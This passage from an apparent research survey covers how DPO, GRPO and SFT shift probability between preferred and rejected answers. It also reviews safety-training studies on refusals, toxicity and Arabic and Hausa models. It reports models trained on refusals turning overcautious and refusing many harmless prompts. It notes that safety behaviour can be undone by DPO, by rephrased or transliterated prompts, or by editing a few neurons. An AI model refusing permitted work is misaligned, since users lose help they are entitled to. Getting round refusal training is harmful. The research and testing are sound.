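| $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ | $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ | Change in preferred | Change in rejected |
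|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The gap widens in every row, but in the last row the rejected answer becomes more probable even though DPO trains against it. Yuan and colleagues recorded both answers becoming more probable in one experiment on summaries of Reddit posts and less probable in another. They found that the rejected answer often had the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both fall. But a developer who wants to remove an answer cannot assume that using it as the rejected answer in a preference pair will make it less probable.

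### Removing similar pairs, or holding the preferred answer up

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the preference pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate copy of each model on each group. On UltraFeedback, preferred answers always lost more probability in the groups with higher scores, and they became more probable in the groups with the lowest scores.

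Two simpler measures, edit distance and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict which groups would be affected. Pal and colleagues (2024), who had studied the problem earlier, had suspected that pairs differing by only a few edits caused it.

The score partly measures length. Hidden embeddings from current models nearly always have positive inner products with one another, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores therefore tended to have longer rejected answers, so Razin and colleagues adjusted the score for length when they used it for filtering.

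Ordinary DPO on a set of safety data had made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. Most of the pairs in that data contained two refusals, like "No" and "Never" but longer. Using the filter to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also prevented it, but keeping more did not.

Discarding at least 85% of the pairs loses a lot of training data, and the filter may also remove useful pairs. For example, if two refund replies differ only in "30" and "90", the pair shows precisely what the mistake is, but the model probably represents the replies almost identically. The shop would do better to start with pairs in which one reply clearly states the rule and the other fully describes the form, and leave out pairs in which both replies state the rule and one is slightly more polite.

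A developer can also keep all the pairs and directly train the model to make the preferred answer more probable, for example by adding an SFT term to the loss. Pal and colleagues proposed a conditional version which, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, adds a penalty to DPO's loss only when the preferred answer is less probable than it was under the reference model.

In the safety experiment, adding an ordinary SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusals further. This is plausible because an SFT term protects one specific answer and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. If a pair still pushes the model towards "Yes", the term must counteract that push at every step.

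Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026. In vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) found that the preferred answer's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. Its remedy acts mostly on the rejected answer and holds the preferred one steady. DPO derives its loss from a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes that penalty instead.

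### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland found that when they trained models with DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less probable. Since probabilities add to one, some other text must have become more probable.

Their explanation starts with what happens when training penalises a single token. With a step of size $\eta$, the scores change by

$$\Delta a_i = \eta\,(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y^-])$$

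Penalising a token reverses the sign of the SFT update. The penalised token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so a token with probability 0.6 gets twice the increase of a token with probability 0.3. After the softmax, the most probable of these other tokens has become more probable relative to the rest.

Suppose the shop's assistant starts its answer to a late refund request with "No" 30% of the time and with "Yes", which leads to the 90-day form, 60% of the time. The shop pays someone to write bad replies, and one of them starts with "Absolutely", which the assistant would hardly ever write. The table shows the effects of a step of size one against "Absolutely" and the same step against "Yes".

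| First token | Before | After penalising "Absolutely" | After penalising "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.438 |
| No | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.441 |
| Sorry | 0.099 | 0.068 | 0.119 |
| Absolutely | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |

"Absolutely" had almost no probability to lose, so most of the probability "Yes" gained came from "No" and "Sorry". After five steps of penalising "Absolutely", "Yes" would have a probability of 0.97 and "No" 0.03, so the shop's penalty on a bad reply would make its assistant's worst habit, opening with "Yes", nearly universal. Penalising "Yes" itself works as intended, because it has a lot of probability to lose and much of that goes to the correct opening.

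Ren and Sutherland proved that when training penalises one option in a simple classifier with fixed features, that option always becomes less probable and the most probable of the others always becomes more probable. All the other options gain equally if the model spreads its probability evenly, but if one option dominates, the rest usually lose probability. They lose more when the penalised option was already improbable. Language models tend to have very uneven distributions, and a rejected answer from another source often contains tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

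To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answers. The total for these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger gain than SFT produced for the preferred answers themselves (−130 to −90). These tokens don't necessarily form a good or even coherent answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability also explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

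A longer SFT stage before DPO made the later decline faster. This fits the explanation, because SFT makes the distribution more uneven and eventually makes the rejected answers less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a related problem in vision-language models and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already assigns low probability but whose gradients remain large.

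### Penalising answers the model would really give

If penalties on improbable answers cause the squeezing effect, a developer can penalise probable ones instead. On-policy pairs do this, because answers sampled from the model are usually fairly probable. The squeezing effect may partly explain why Tajwar and colleagues got better results from newly generated answers.

Ren and Sutherland also tested a less obvious remedy, fine-tuning the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO. This makes the rejected answers probable enough to penalise safely. They used a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and had ChatGPT and Claude compare its answers with those of a model trained the usual way. The table shows how often each judge preferred the new method.

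| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model trained on both answers was slightly worse before DPO, as expected. With DPO, it overtook the other model and stayed ahead, although the judges disagreed about the size of its lead. During DPO, other answers lost probability more slowly in this model and the most probable tokens gained less, so the method seems to have helped for the reason Ren and Sutherland proposed.

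I would hesitate to recommend this to the shop. Many rejected answers in HH-RLHF are reasonable, so imitating them does little damage. Training an assistant to describe the 90-day form and hoping DPO will remove the habit later is more obviously risky. Sampling rejected replies from the assistant should achieve the same thing without teaching it new mistakes.

### How the two explanations fit together

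The squeezing effect and likelihood displacement both refer to a fall in the preferred answer's probability, but they come with different explanations. The single-token experiments show that squeezing cannot fully explain the fall. Some researchers still treat the two terms as synonyms, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does so while tracing the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply.

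During DPO, the probability OLMo gave "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. If training had only penalised "Never" and left the features unchanged, the lost probability would have gone mainly to "No", the most probable alternative. Razin and colleagues' explanation depends on the fact that "No" and "Never" mean nearly the same thing. This similarity has no effect in Ren and Sutherland's classifier, because every option there has its own independent weights.

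The preferred answer also partly protects against squeezing at the first token where the answers differ. If the shop pairs "No" with "Absolutely" there, the softmax terms cancel, and a pairwise step of size one raises the probability of "No" from 0.30 to 0.54. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and expect squeezing to matter when the preceding text differs, as it does in a real pair for every token after the first difference. For example, the loss penalises the tokens that follow "Absolutely, you can", but the preferred answer does not begin with those words.

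The explanations also make different predictions about on-policy data. Razin and colleagues generated the responses in their safety pairs with the models they were training, which should have limited squeezing, but displacement was severe. Displacement did not occur when they used pairs written by a variety of other models and labelled by people. On-policy sampling therefore doesn't prevent displacement when the two responses in a pair are too similar.

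Similarity alone does not explain much about where probability goes in long answers. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to describe in general, though the record of the most probable tokens provides some evidence. *Rethinking DPO* adds that when the preferred and rejected answers both become less probable on average, the probability moves to answers outside the data that nobody has judged.

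Both mechanisms probably operate in ordinary DPO. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single step on a single pair still raised the probability of the preferred answer, lowered that of the rejected one and hardly affected unrelated answers, but it also raised the probability of answers with meanings similar to the preferred one. The paper suggests that this spillover can cause displacement when many pairs interact. As of September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still described similarity between the answers as only a suggested cause.

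The shop can follow the practical advice from both explanations. It should sample bad replies from its own assistant, then pair each with a reply that differs in substance.

### Correct steps inside wrong solutions

Reinforcement learning can lower the probability of good answers too. In the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren compared GRPO with a version that learns only from correct solutions. After one update, the correct solutions to most mathematics problems had gained more probability under this version than under GRPO.

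One reason is that GRPO also penalises the correct steps in a wrong solution. When asked how many odd primes are below 30, a model correctly listed the primes below 30 but later left out 29 and answered eight instead of nine. A correct solution contains the same list, so penalising the list makes that solution less probable too.

Ren and colleagues calculated which tokens in the wrong solutions, when penalised, would most lower the probability of the correct ones, and removed the penalty from those tokens. The correct solutions gained more probability than they did under ordinary GRPO or when the researchers removed the penalty from the same number of random tokens. Across five experiments with small Qwen models, the average score on mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

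Larger gains in probability do not always lead to higher final scores. On a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, training on correct solutions alone produced larger gains in probability than GRPO but a lower average score, 39.8 against 41.1. The version with selective penalties scored 41.9. Ren notes that a model can become more confident in certain correct answers without reasoning any better.

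### What each half of the loss does over a training run

Log-probabilities also show only the combined effect of raising one answer and lowering another, so they cannot show how much of a change came from each. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Yue Wang and colleagues separate the two effects with a method called endpoint probing.

The researchers first train a model to the end and record its answers to a set of prompts that they kept out of training. These answers are the endpoints. They then return to earlier checkpoints and ask whether the next update would have made those answers more probable. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the endpoints and $\mathcal{L}$ is any part of the training loss, the score is

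$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Because gradients add, the researchers can score the half of the DPO loss that raises the probability of preferred answers separately from the half that lowers the probability of rejected ones. A positive score means that half moves the model towards the answers it eventually gives. When the researchers applied single updates to copies of a model, the actual changes matched the scores almost perfectly.

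A negative score doesn't mean that an update did harm, because the endpoint is only where the model ended up and may be a bad answer.

As a check, the researchers examined NPO, the unlearning method that uses only bad answers. Its updates pointed towards the final answers at every checkpoint, but less closely as training continued.

The results for DPO on Pythia-2.8B, trained on UltraFeedback, depended on the prompts. On other UltraFeedback prompts, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative half had no clear effect of this kind. The helpfulness part of HH-RLHF covers similar tasks, but the model had not trained on it. On those prompts, the positive half pointed towards the final answers early in training and the negative half pointed away from them, but later the two switched directions. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters showed the same reversal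 between steps 120 and 150.

This suggests that rejected answers may matter most for questions that the preference data do not cover, such as the shop's question about shoes. The researchers propose this as a possible reason why DPO generalises better than SFT. But they measured where probability moved during training, not whether the rejected answers improved the model's responses to unfamiliar questions.

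PPO and GRPO behaved differently. Updates on well-rewarded text consistently pointed towards the final answers, and those on poorly rewarded text consistently pointed away from them. In PPO, the two kinds of update nearly cancelled out, although neither was small. The researchers think that the penalties keep the model trying alternatives, which agrees with the entropy evidence from the mathematics experiments.

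On-policy data alone does not explain the difference. The researchers ran an online version of DPO, in which the model wrote new answers before every update and a reward model ranked them. The halves still changed roles at about the same stage as before. From this single training run, the researchers conclude that the form of the loss and the kind of feedback may matter more than where the answers came from.

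The researchers tested whether updates that point away from the final answers are useful by removing them. They trained one set of models without the negative half early on, and another without the positive half later. Both changes lowered the rate at which GPT-5.5 preferred the models' answers to an SFT model's. The researchers infer that each half usefully restrains the other while the other dominates.

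The paper's improved method makes this inference less secure. It starts with only the positive half of the loss, gradually shifts to the negative half, and in some runs ends with only the negative half. For Qwen, it used only the positive half for the first 100 steps, and the ablation without the negative half covered the first 120 steps. Yet the improved method beat ordinary DPO. On Qwen, DPO won 72.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, while several alternative schedules won between 83.6% and 87.9%. On Llama3-8B, DPO won 67.1% and the alternatives won between 69.5% and 77.5%.

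The two results do not strictly contradict each other. The improved method doubled the weight of whichever half was active alone, while the ablations left that weight unchanged, and the researchers evaluated the improved method only after models had gone through both phases. Together, the results suggest that developers can leave out the negative half until the model has learned the preferred answers, much as they usually run SFT before DPO. The bad answers may therefore still be useful even if a developer finds the negative half harmful early in training.

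## Experiments on refusals and toxic text

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to write a fake receipt so that they can claim a refund. The assistant should refuse, and SFT can teach it to do so with example refusals, just as it teaches any other good answer. The training data doesn't need to include a fake receipt.

Refusals are unusually easy to teach by imitation, because SFT directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only at the point where it first differs from the good one. Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways, such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't", so training on a few hundred of them repeatedly raises the probability of those openings, and an answer that begins that way is usually harmless throughout.

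### A few hundred refusals

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how many refusals a model needs. They fine-tuned an early seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe replies, most of which were refusals. The harmful requests came from questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned these questions into instructions and wrote the replies.

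Without the added examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made its answers much less harmful and hardly changed its scores on general benchmarks. A larger LLaMA model and a Falcon model behaved similarly.

This is the strongest case against reading "cannot" literally. The model gave far fewer harmful answers even though the loss contained none. Bad behaviour influenced the data only in that people had to know which requests were harmful in order to collect them.

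Safety training also made the model too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with needless caution.

A model that refuses every request fits a set of refusals perfectly, so training on that set alone does not correct it. Gold's trainee faced the same difficulty with a log of approved refunds. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five Arabic-capable models only on refusals. Three were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two reached that level within thirty.

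Training on more examples of good answers can reduce needless refusals. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. They kept 1,539 refusals in the training mix and varied the share of general instructions from 10% to 60%. Needless refusals fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%, a difference of only two answers on the 34 test prompts. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. Before safety training, the model refused between 1% and 3% of harmful requests.

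The choice of good answers matters as well as their number. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording as well as refusals reduced both needless refusals and unsafe answers, compared with training on refusals alone. The researchers also replaced demonstrations from another source with the model's own answers that had passed a check. In one series of runs, this cut needless refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, although unsafe answers became slightly more common.

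### SFT, DPO and the two together

Preference pairs can also teach a model when to refuse. One pair can rank a refusal above a fake receipt, and another can rank a helpful reply about knives above a needless refusal. Researchers have often compared training on such pairs with SFT, but they have seldom used the same data for both.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) comes close to a controlled test. The study started with two models without any safety training, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and used prompts about violence from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of harmful prompts and answers. A larger model wrote the preferred answer to each prompt, and the dataset's existing answer served as the rejected one. One copy of each model only imitated the preferred answers, while other copies did this and then trained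 on the pairs. The safety score is the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag.

After SFT alone, OLMo scored 95.6% on violence and 99.8% on cybercrime. Adding DPO lowered these scores to 63.1% and 74.5%. Adding KTO or ORPO instead kept both above 95%, so the rejected answers alone cannot explain the drop. Llama also stayed above 95% with DPO. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that, in some models, DPO can overwrite what the model learned from SFT.

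The same study also has a result in favour of bad answers. The researchers trained on cybercrime prompts with the dataset's own answers, where the preferred answer is only the safer of two and may still be harmful. The table shows OLMo's scores after training on these answers without an SFT stage.

| Training of OLMo-3-7B | Cybercrime | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 48.2% |
| DPO | 55.2% | 58.1% |
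| KTO | 74.5% | 76.5% |

After SFT on the preferred cybercrime answers, both models reached only 39% to 42% on violence. These results fit Geng and colleagues' work on weak answers. Imitation may be enough when the demonstrations are clear refusals, but when they are only less bad than the alternative, it misses the information in the comparison between the two.

Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, also used one dataset for every method, but with a much smaller model, OPT-350M, and only 50 violent prompts. A reward model classified 42% of the answers as harmless before training, 48% after SFT, 36% after DPO and 44% after both. The difference between SFT and the combination is two answers, and DPO had half as many passes through the data as SFT. The combination was the most helpful, at 66% against 56% for SFT. Pant concludes that the combination did best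 on every measure, but SFT alone scored higher on harmlessness.

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the preferred answers from a safety dataset translated into Hausa, a West African language. They then applied DPO to the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A judge model graded the language quality of each refusal, with 1 as the best possible score.

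| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| SFT, then DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| SFT, then DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. But the table is also consistent with DPO simply undoing much of the SFT, since after DPO the models were almost back where they had started on all these measures. The results on harmful prompts don't show which explanation is right, because even the untrained model was counted as refusing all of them, often when it had failed to engage with the Hausa prompt at all.

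Zbib and colleagues tested the two stages on 12,077 Arabic prompts written by people. Their preference pairs ranked refusals above harmful answers and helpful answers above refusals. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The study had no directly comparable DPO result for Fanar.

| Model | Before | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
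| ALLaM-7B | 86.2 / 19.4 | 92.3 / 16.5 | 88.1 / 16.3 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 74.7 / 28.8 | 90.0 / 14.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 92.8 / 22.0 | 96.2 / 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 92.8 / 22.6 | 86.1 / 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 92.4 / 18.6 | 89.5 / 13.7 |

DPO made three models refuse fewer harmless and harmful prompts and made Llama refuse more of both, so no model improved on both measures. The trade-off looks reasonable for Qwen2.5-7B, whose needless refusals fell by 4.9 points while its refusals of harmful prompts fell by 2.9. It looks poor for ALLaM, whose needless refusals fell by only 0.2 points while its refusals of harmful prompts fell by 4.2. A developer can make similar trade-offs with SFT alone by changing the proportion of harmless examples in the training data. When Zbib and colleagues raised it from 70% to 95%, ALLaM's needless refusals fell from 28.1% to 17.7%,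 and its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 94.7% to 92.4%.

The outcome can also depend on incidental details of training. Two DPO runs on Llama, whose labels differ only in the order of the training data, ended with needless refusal rates of 29.5% and 74.8%. For harmless prompts, the SFT and DPO data in this study also came from different sources, so the table compares whole training recipes and cannot isolate the effect of the bad answers.

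In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), applying DPO after SFT made the model safer but increased needless refusals. The share of harmless prompts it handled correctly fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. With a standard way of selecting the preference pairs, safety reached 100%, but that share fell as low as 51.8%.

Skipping SFT seems to be a mistake. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), models trained with DPO alone had harm rates 8% to 10% higher than models that had SFT first. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which trains a small add-on to an existing model, reports that SFT alone gave limited safety gains and DPO alone damaged text quality, while using both gave safe and fluent answers.

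### A perfect score in training and no refusals

Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times before turning to SFT, and it never stopped their models from complying with harmful requests. In the most instructive attempt, they paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had given. By the end of training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03. But it refused none of 16 new harmful requests, and it complied with all four training prompts they tried.

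The training record helps to explain this. The implicit reward of the preferred answers rose to 0.85. With $\beta = 0.1$, their log-probability had therefore risen by

$$\frac{0.85}{0.1} = 8.5$$

which makes a refusal about 4,900 times more probable. If it started at one in a million, it would now appear about once in 200 answers. The log-probability of the rejected answers had fallen by only 1.8, to about a sixth of their original probability, and the model had many other ways to comply.

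The preferred answers became more probable, so this was not likelihood displacement. But a large margin doesn't show which answer the model will generate on its own, which depends heavily on the first few tokens. At a margin of 1.03, DPO's weight on a pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.26, so training was still having some effect, and more training might have produced refusals. Menezes and colleagues did not run SFT on the same pairs, so the contrast with their later success is only suggestive.

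*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) provides evidence that the opening of an answer is important. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, once with ordinary DPO and once after cutting the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one, to give the beginnings more weight. On AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, Mistral 7B gave safe responses to 45.2% of the instructions after ordinary DPO and 82.1% after training on the shortened answers. For Llama-3 8B, the figures were 78.3% and 87.3%. The researchers attribute the gain to safe and unsafe answers usually diverging early.

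### Training for refusals that made models comply

Razin and colleagues found a worse failure than no effect. They wanted to make two moderately safe chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, and they followed the standard on-policy recipe:

1. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench.
2. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals beat non-refusals.
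3. If both answers were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them.
4. The researchers trained each model with DPO on the pairs from 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

Because the models already refused most of these requests, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
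| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop, because the data included no harmless requests and no pairs in which compliance was preferred to a refusal. Probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning, as it had with "No" and "Never".

The reward model's choices between similar answers did not cause the fall in refusals either, because choosing at random gave similar results. Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of two refusals, and when they trained them only on pairs of two non-refusals.

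Both the filter for similar pairs and the added SFT term prevented this collapse. The shop could apply a crude version of the filter by hand. If both of its assistant's answers refuse to write a fake receipt, the shop should leave that pair out or keep one refusal as a demonstration.

DPO may also fit its safety data too closely. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report severe overfitting and attribute it to the model understanding one answer in a pair better than the other. Their method adjusts how strongly training acts on each answer.

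### What DPO changes inside a model

A model that stops writing harmful text may have lost the ability to do so, or may still have it but rarely use it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internals of GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to find out which DPO causes.

Each layer of such a model contains a block of artificial neurons. If $x$ is the vector that enters the block, the block adds

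$$\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

to the model's internal state. The key vector $k_i$ and the function $f$ determine how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the input. The value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron contributes, and it makes some tokens more probable and others less so.

Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the direction the classifier had learned. Many of these vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the model's final layer reduced an automatic toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

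The training pairs for DPO used sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's most probable one. GPT-2 also produced the rejected continuation, while a second program steered it towards toxic language. On 1,199 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

DPO hardly changed the model's weights. Every set of weights, including the vectors that promote insults, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between its values before and after training. According to Lee and colleagues, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the internal state so that it activated the toxic neurons less, so DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it.

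They tested this by reversing the effect. Multiplying the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten made those neurons respond to more inputs and returned the toxicity score to 0.458. The model still predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) later corrected part of this account. Setting only the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their activity levels after DPO reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity for GPT-2 medium, 16.5% for Mistral-7B, and about 3% or less for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

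Most of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the internal state away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, so the improvement was the difference between two large opposing sums. Some of the helpful neurons promoted the opposite of toxic language. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of all the helpful neurons, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in Gemma and Llama.

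The correction is that toxic neurons are a small part of the mechanism. The other finding still holds, because the value vectors from before and after DPO again had a cosine similarity of 0.99. DPO therefore seems to change how the model uses its abilities more than which abilities it has.

Most of the improvement in these experiments probably came from the toxic continuations, because GPT-2 would already have written the preferred ones and imitating them should have taught it very little. However, the experiments didn't include a copy of the model trained with SFT, so they can't show whether refusals learned by imitation are more deeply rooted. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps its changes small and scattered. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty.

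### Labelling bad text during pretraining

All these methods start with a model that has already learned to write harmful text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to intervene earlier. An automatic scorer rated the pretraining text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each piece. To get acceptable text from the finished model, a user starts the prompt with the "good" marker. Chain of Hindsight applies the same idea to fine-tuning.

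The markers reduced undesirable text by up to ten times and left the model about as capable as ordinary pretraining would have. They also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. Alternatives such as leaving out bad text or penalising it with an unlikelihood term gave a worse balance between safety and ability. This is more evidence that a model can learn what to avoid through imitation when the data are labelled.

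*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines how the end of pretraining affects later stages by comparing models that finished pretraining on web text with models that finished on safety-related text. Both kinds then went through SFT and through DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. DPO reversed some of the refusals learned in SFT, lowering the refusal rate by 9.1 points in the web-text models and 6.8 points in the safety-text models. The safety text thus gave modest protection, and with a lower DPO learning rate the two kinds of model ended up close together. The experiment changed the subject of the text and did not label bad examples, so it supports early intervention in general more than it supports the markers.

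### Prompts unlike the training set

A harm rate is measured on a particular set of prompts, and the true rate for similar prompts may be higher. If a model gives no harmful answers to $n$ independent prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 500 prompts, that is 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. The calculation gives no guarantee for prompts of a different kind.

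The phrasing of a request can affect whether a model refuses it. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. Similarly, the model without this training usually said no when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but often wrote an argument for the claim when told to. Pretraining had given it some knowledge of what was objectionable, but that knowledge often did not stop it from writing such arguments.

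The writing system also affects refusals. Zbib and colleagues found that after SFT, their five models refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts in standard Arabic. They then tested prompts in Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters.

| Model | Harmful Arabizi prompts refused before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 43.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.8% | 88.6% |
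| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | 43.3% |

The training transferred, since every refusal rate rose, but three models still refused at most slightly more than half of the requests. The automatic judge was less reliable on Arabizi, where its labels matched human labels only 77.5% of the time.

Transfer between topics can be much better. OLMo, trained to imitate safe answers about violence, scored 99.8% on cybercrime. Training it with KTO on cybercrime data raised its score on violence by 28 points. GPT-2 was trained on continuations of Wikipedia sentences and became less toxic on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Both demonstrations and bad answers can therefore teach a model something broader than the training examples, but none of these studies establishes that one does so more reliably than the other.

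Refusal rates can understate or overstate how safe a model is. In an audit of 300 answers, Zbib and colleagues found 44 answers to harmful prompts that did not effectively refuse. Only 25 of these were harmful, while others were confused, partly refused or steered the user somewhere safe. The Hausa model's perfect refusal rate mostly reflected how badly it wrote Hausa, and a later version that wrote the language well might comply with the same requests.

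People who want harmful answers also choose their prompts deliberately, so they will look for forms of a request that the training missed. Altering seven neurons restored GPT-2's toxicity, which means the ability was still there. This doesn't prove that a prompt could restore it too, since altering neurons requires access to the model's weights. Before relying on its assistant to refuse fake receipts, the shop should ask for them in other languages, as part of a story and under other names, and it should keep those prompts out of the training data.

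## What developers of released models report

The online shop would probably start with a released model rather than train its assistant from scratch. The model's developer would already have used imitation and some form of negative feedback. Developers' technical reports describe which methods they combined and in what order, and a few give scores after every stage. The reports also show which methods developers keep using, which is informative because a developer with a limited budget has little reason to keep a stage that doesn't help.

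The scores rarely isolate the effect of training on bad answers, because a preference stage usually changes other things too. Developers also tend to tune their settings on the benchmarks they report, which makes each stage look somewhat better than it is, and they may leave out experiments that failed.

The best-documented models are not the strongest. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) note in *Apertus 1.5* that the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that even the strongest open models are usually released without their data and recipes.

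### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 set a precedent for adding an SFT term to the DPO loss. The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 report, from the same year, gave open developers a three-stage sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR needs no reward model because a fixed rule scores each answer, for example by comparing a solution with the known result. Geng and colleagues later matched Tülu 3's DPO stage with their much cheaper weak pairs.

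The institute used the same stages for its next models, OLMo 2, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that they needed much higher learning rates than the earlier recipe.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the next generation, which includes Instruct models that answer directly and Think models that first reason at length. The table tracks the scores of the Instruct model with 32 billion parameters. Higher scores are better in every row. PopQA tests recall of facts.

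| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
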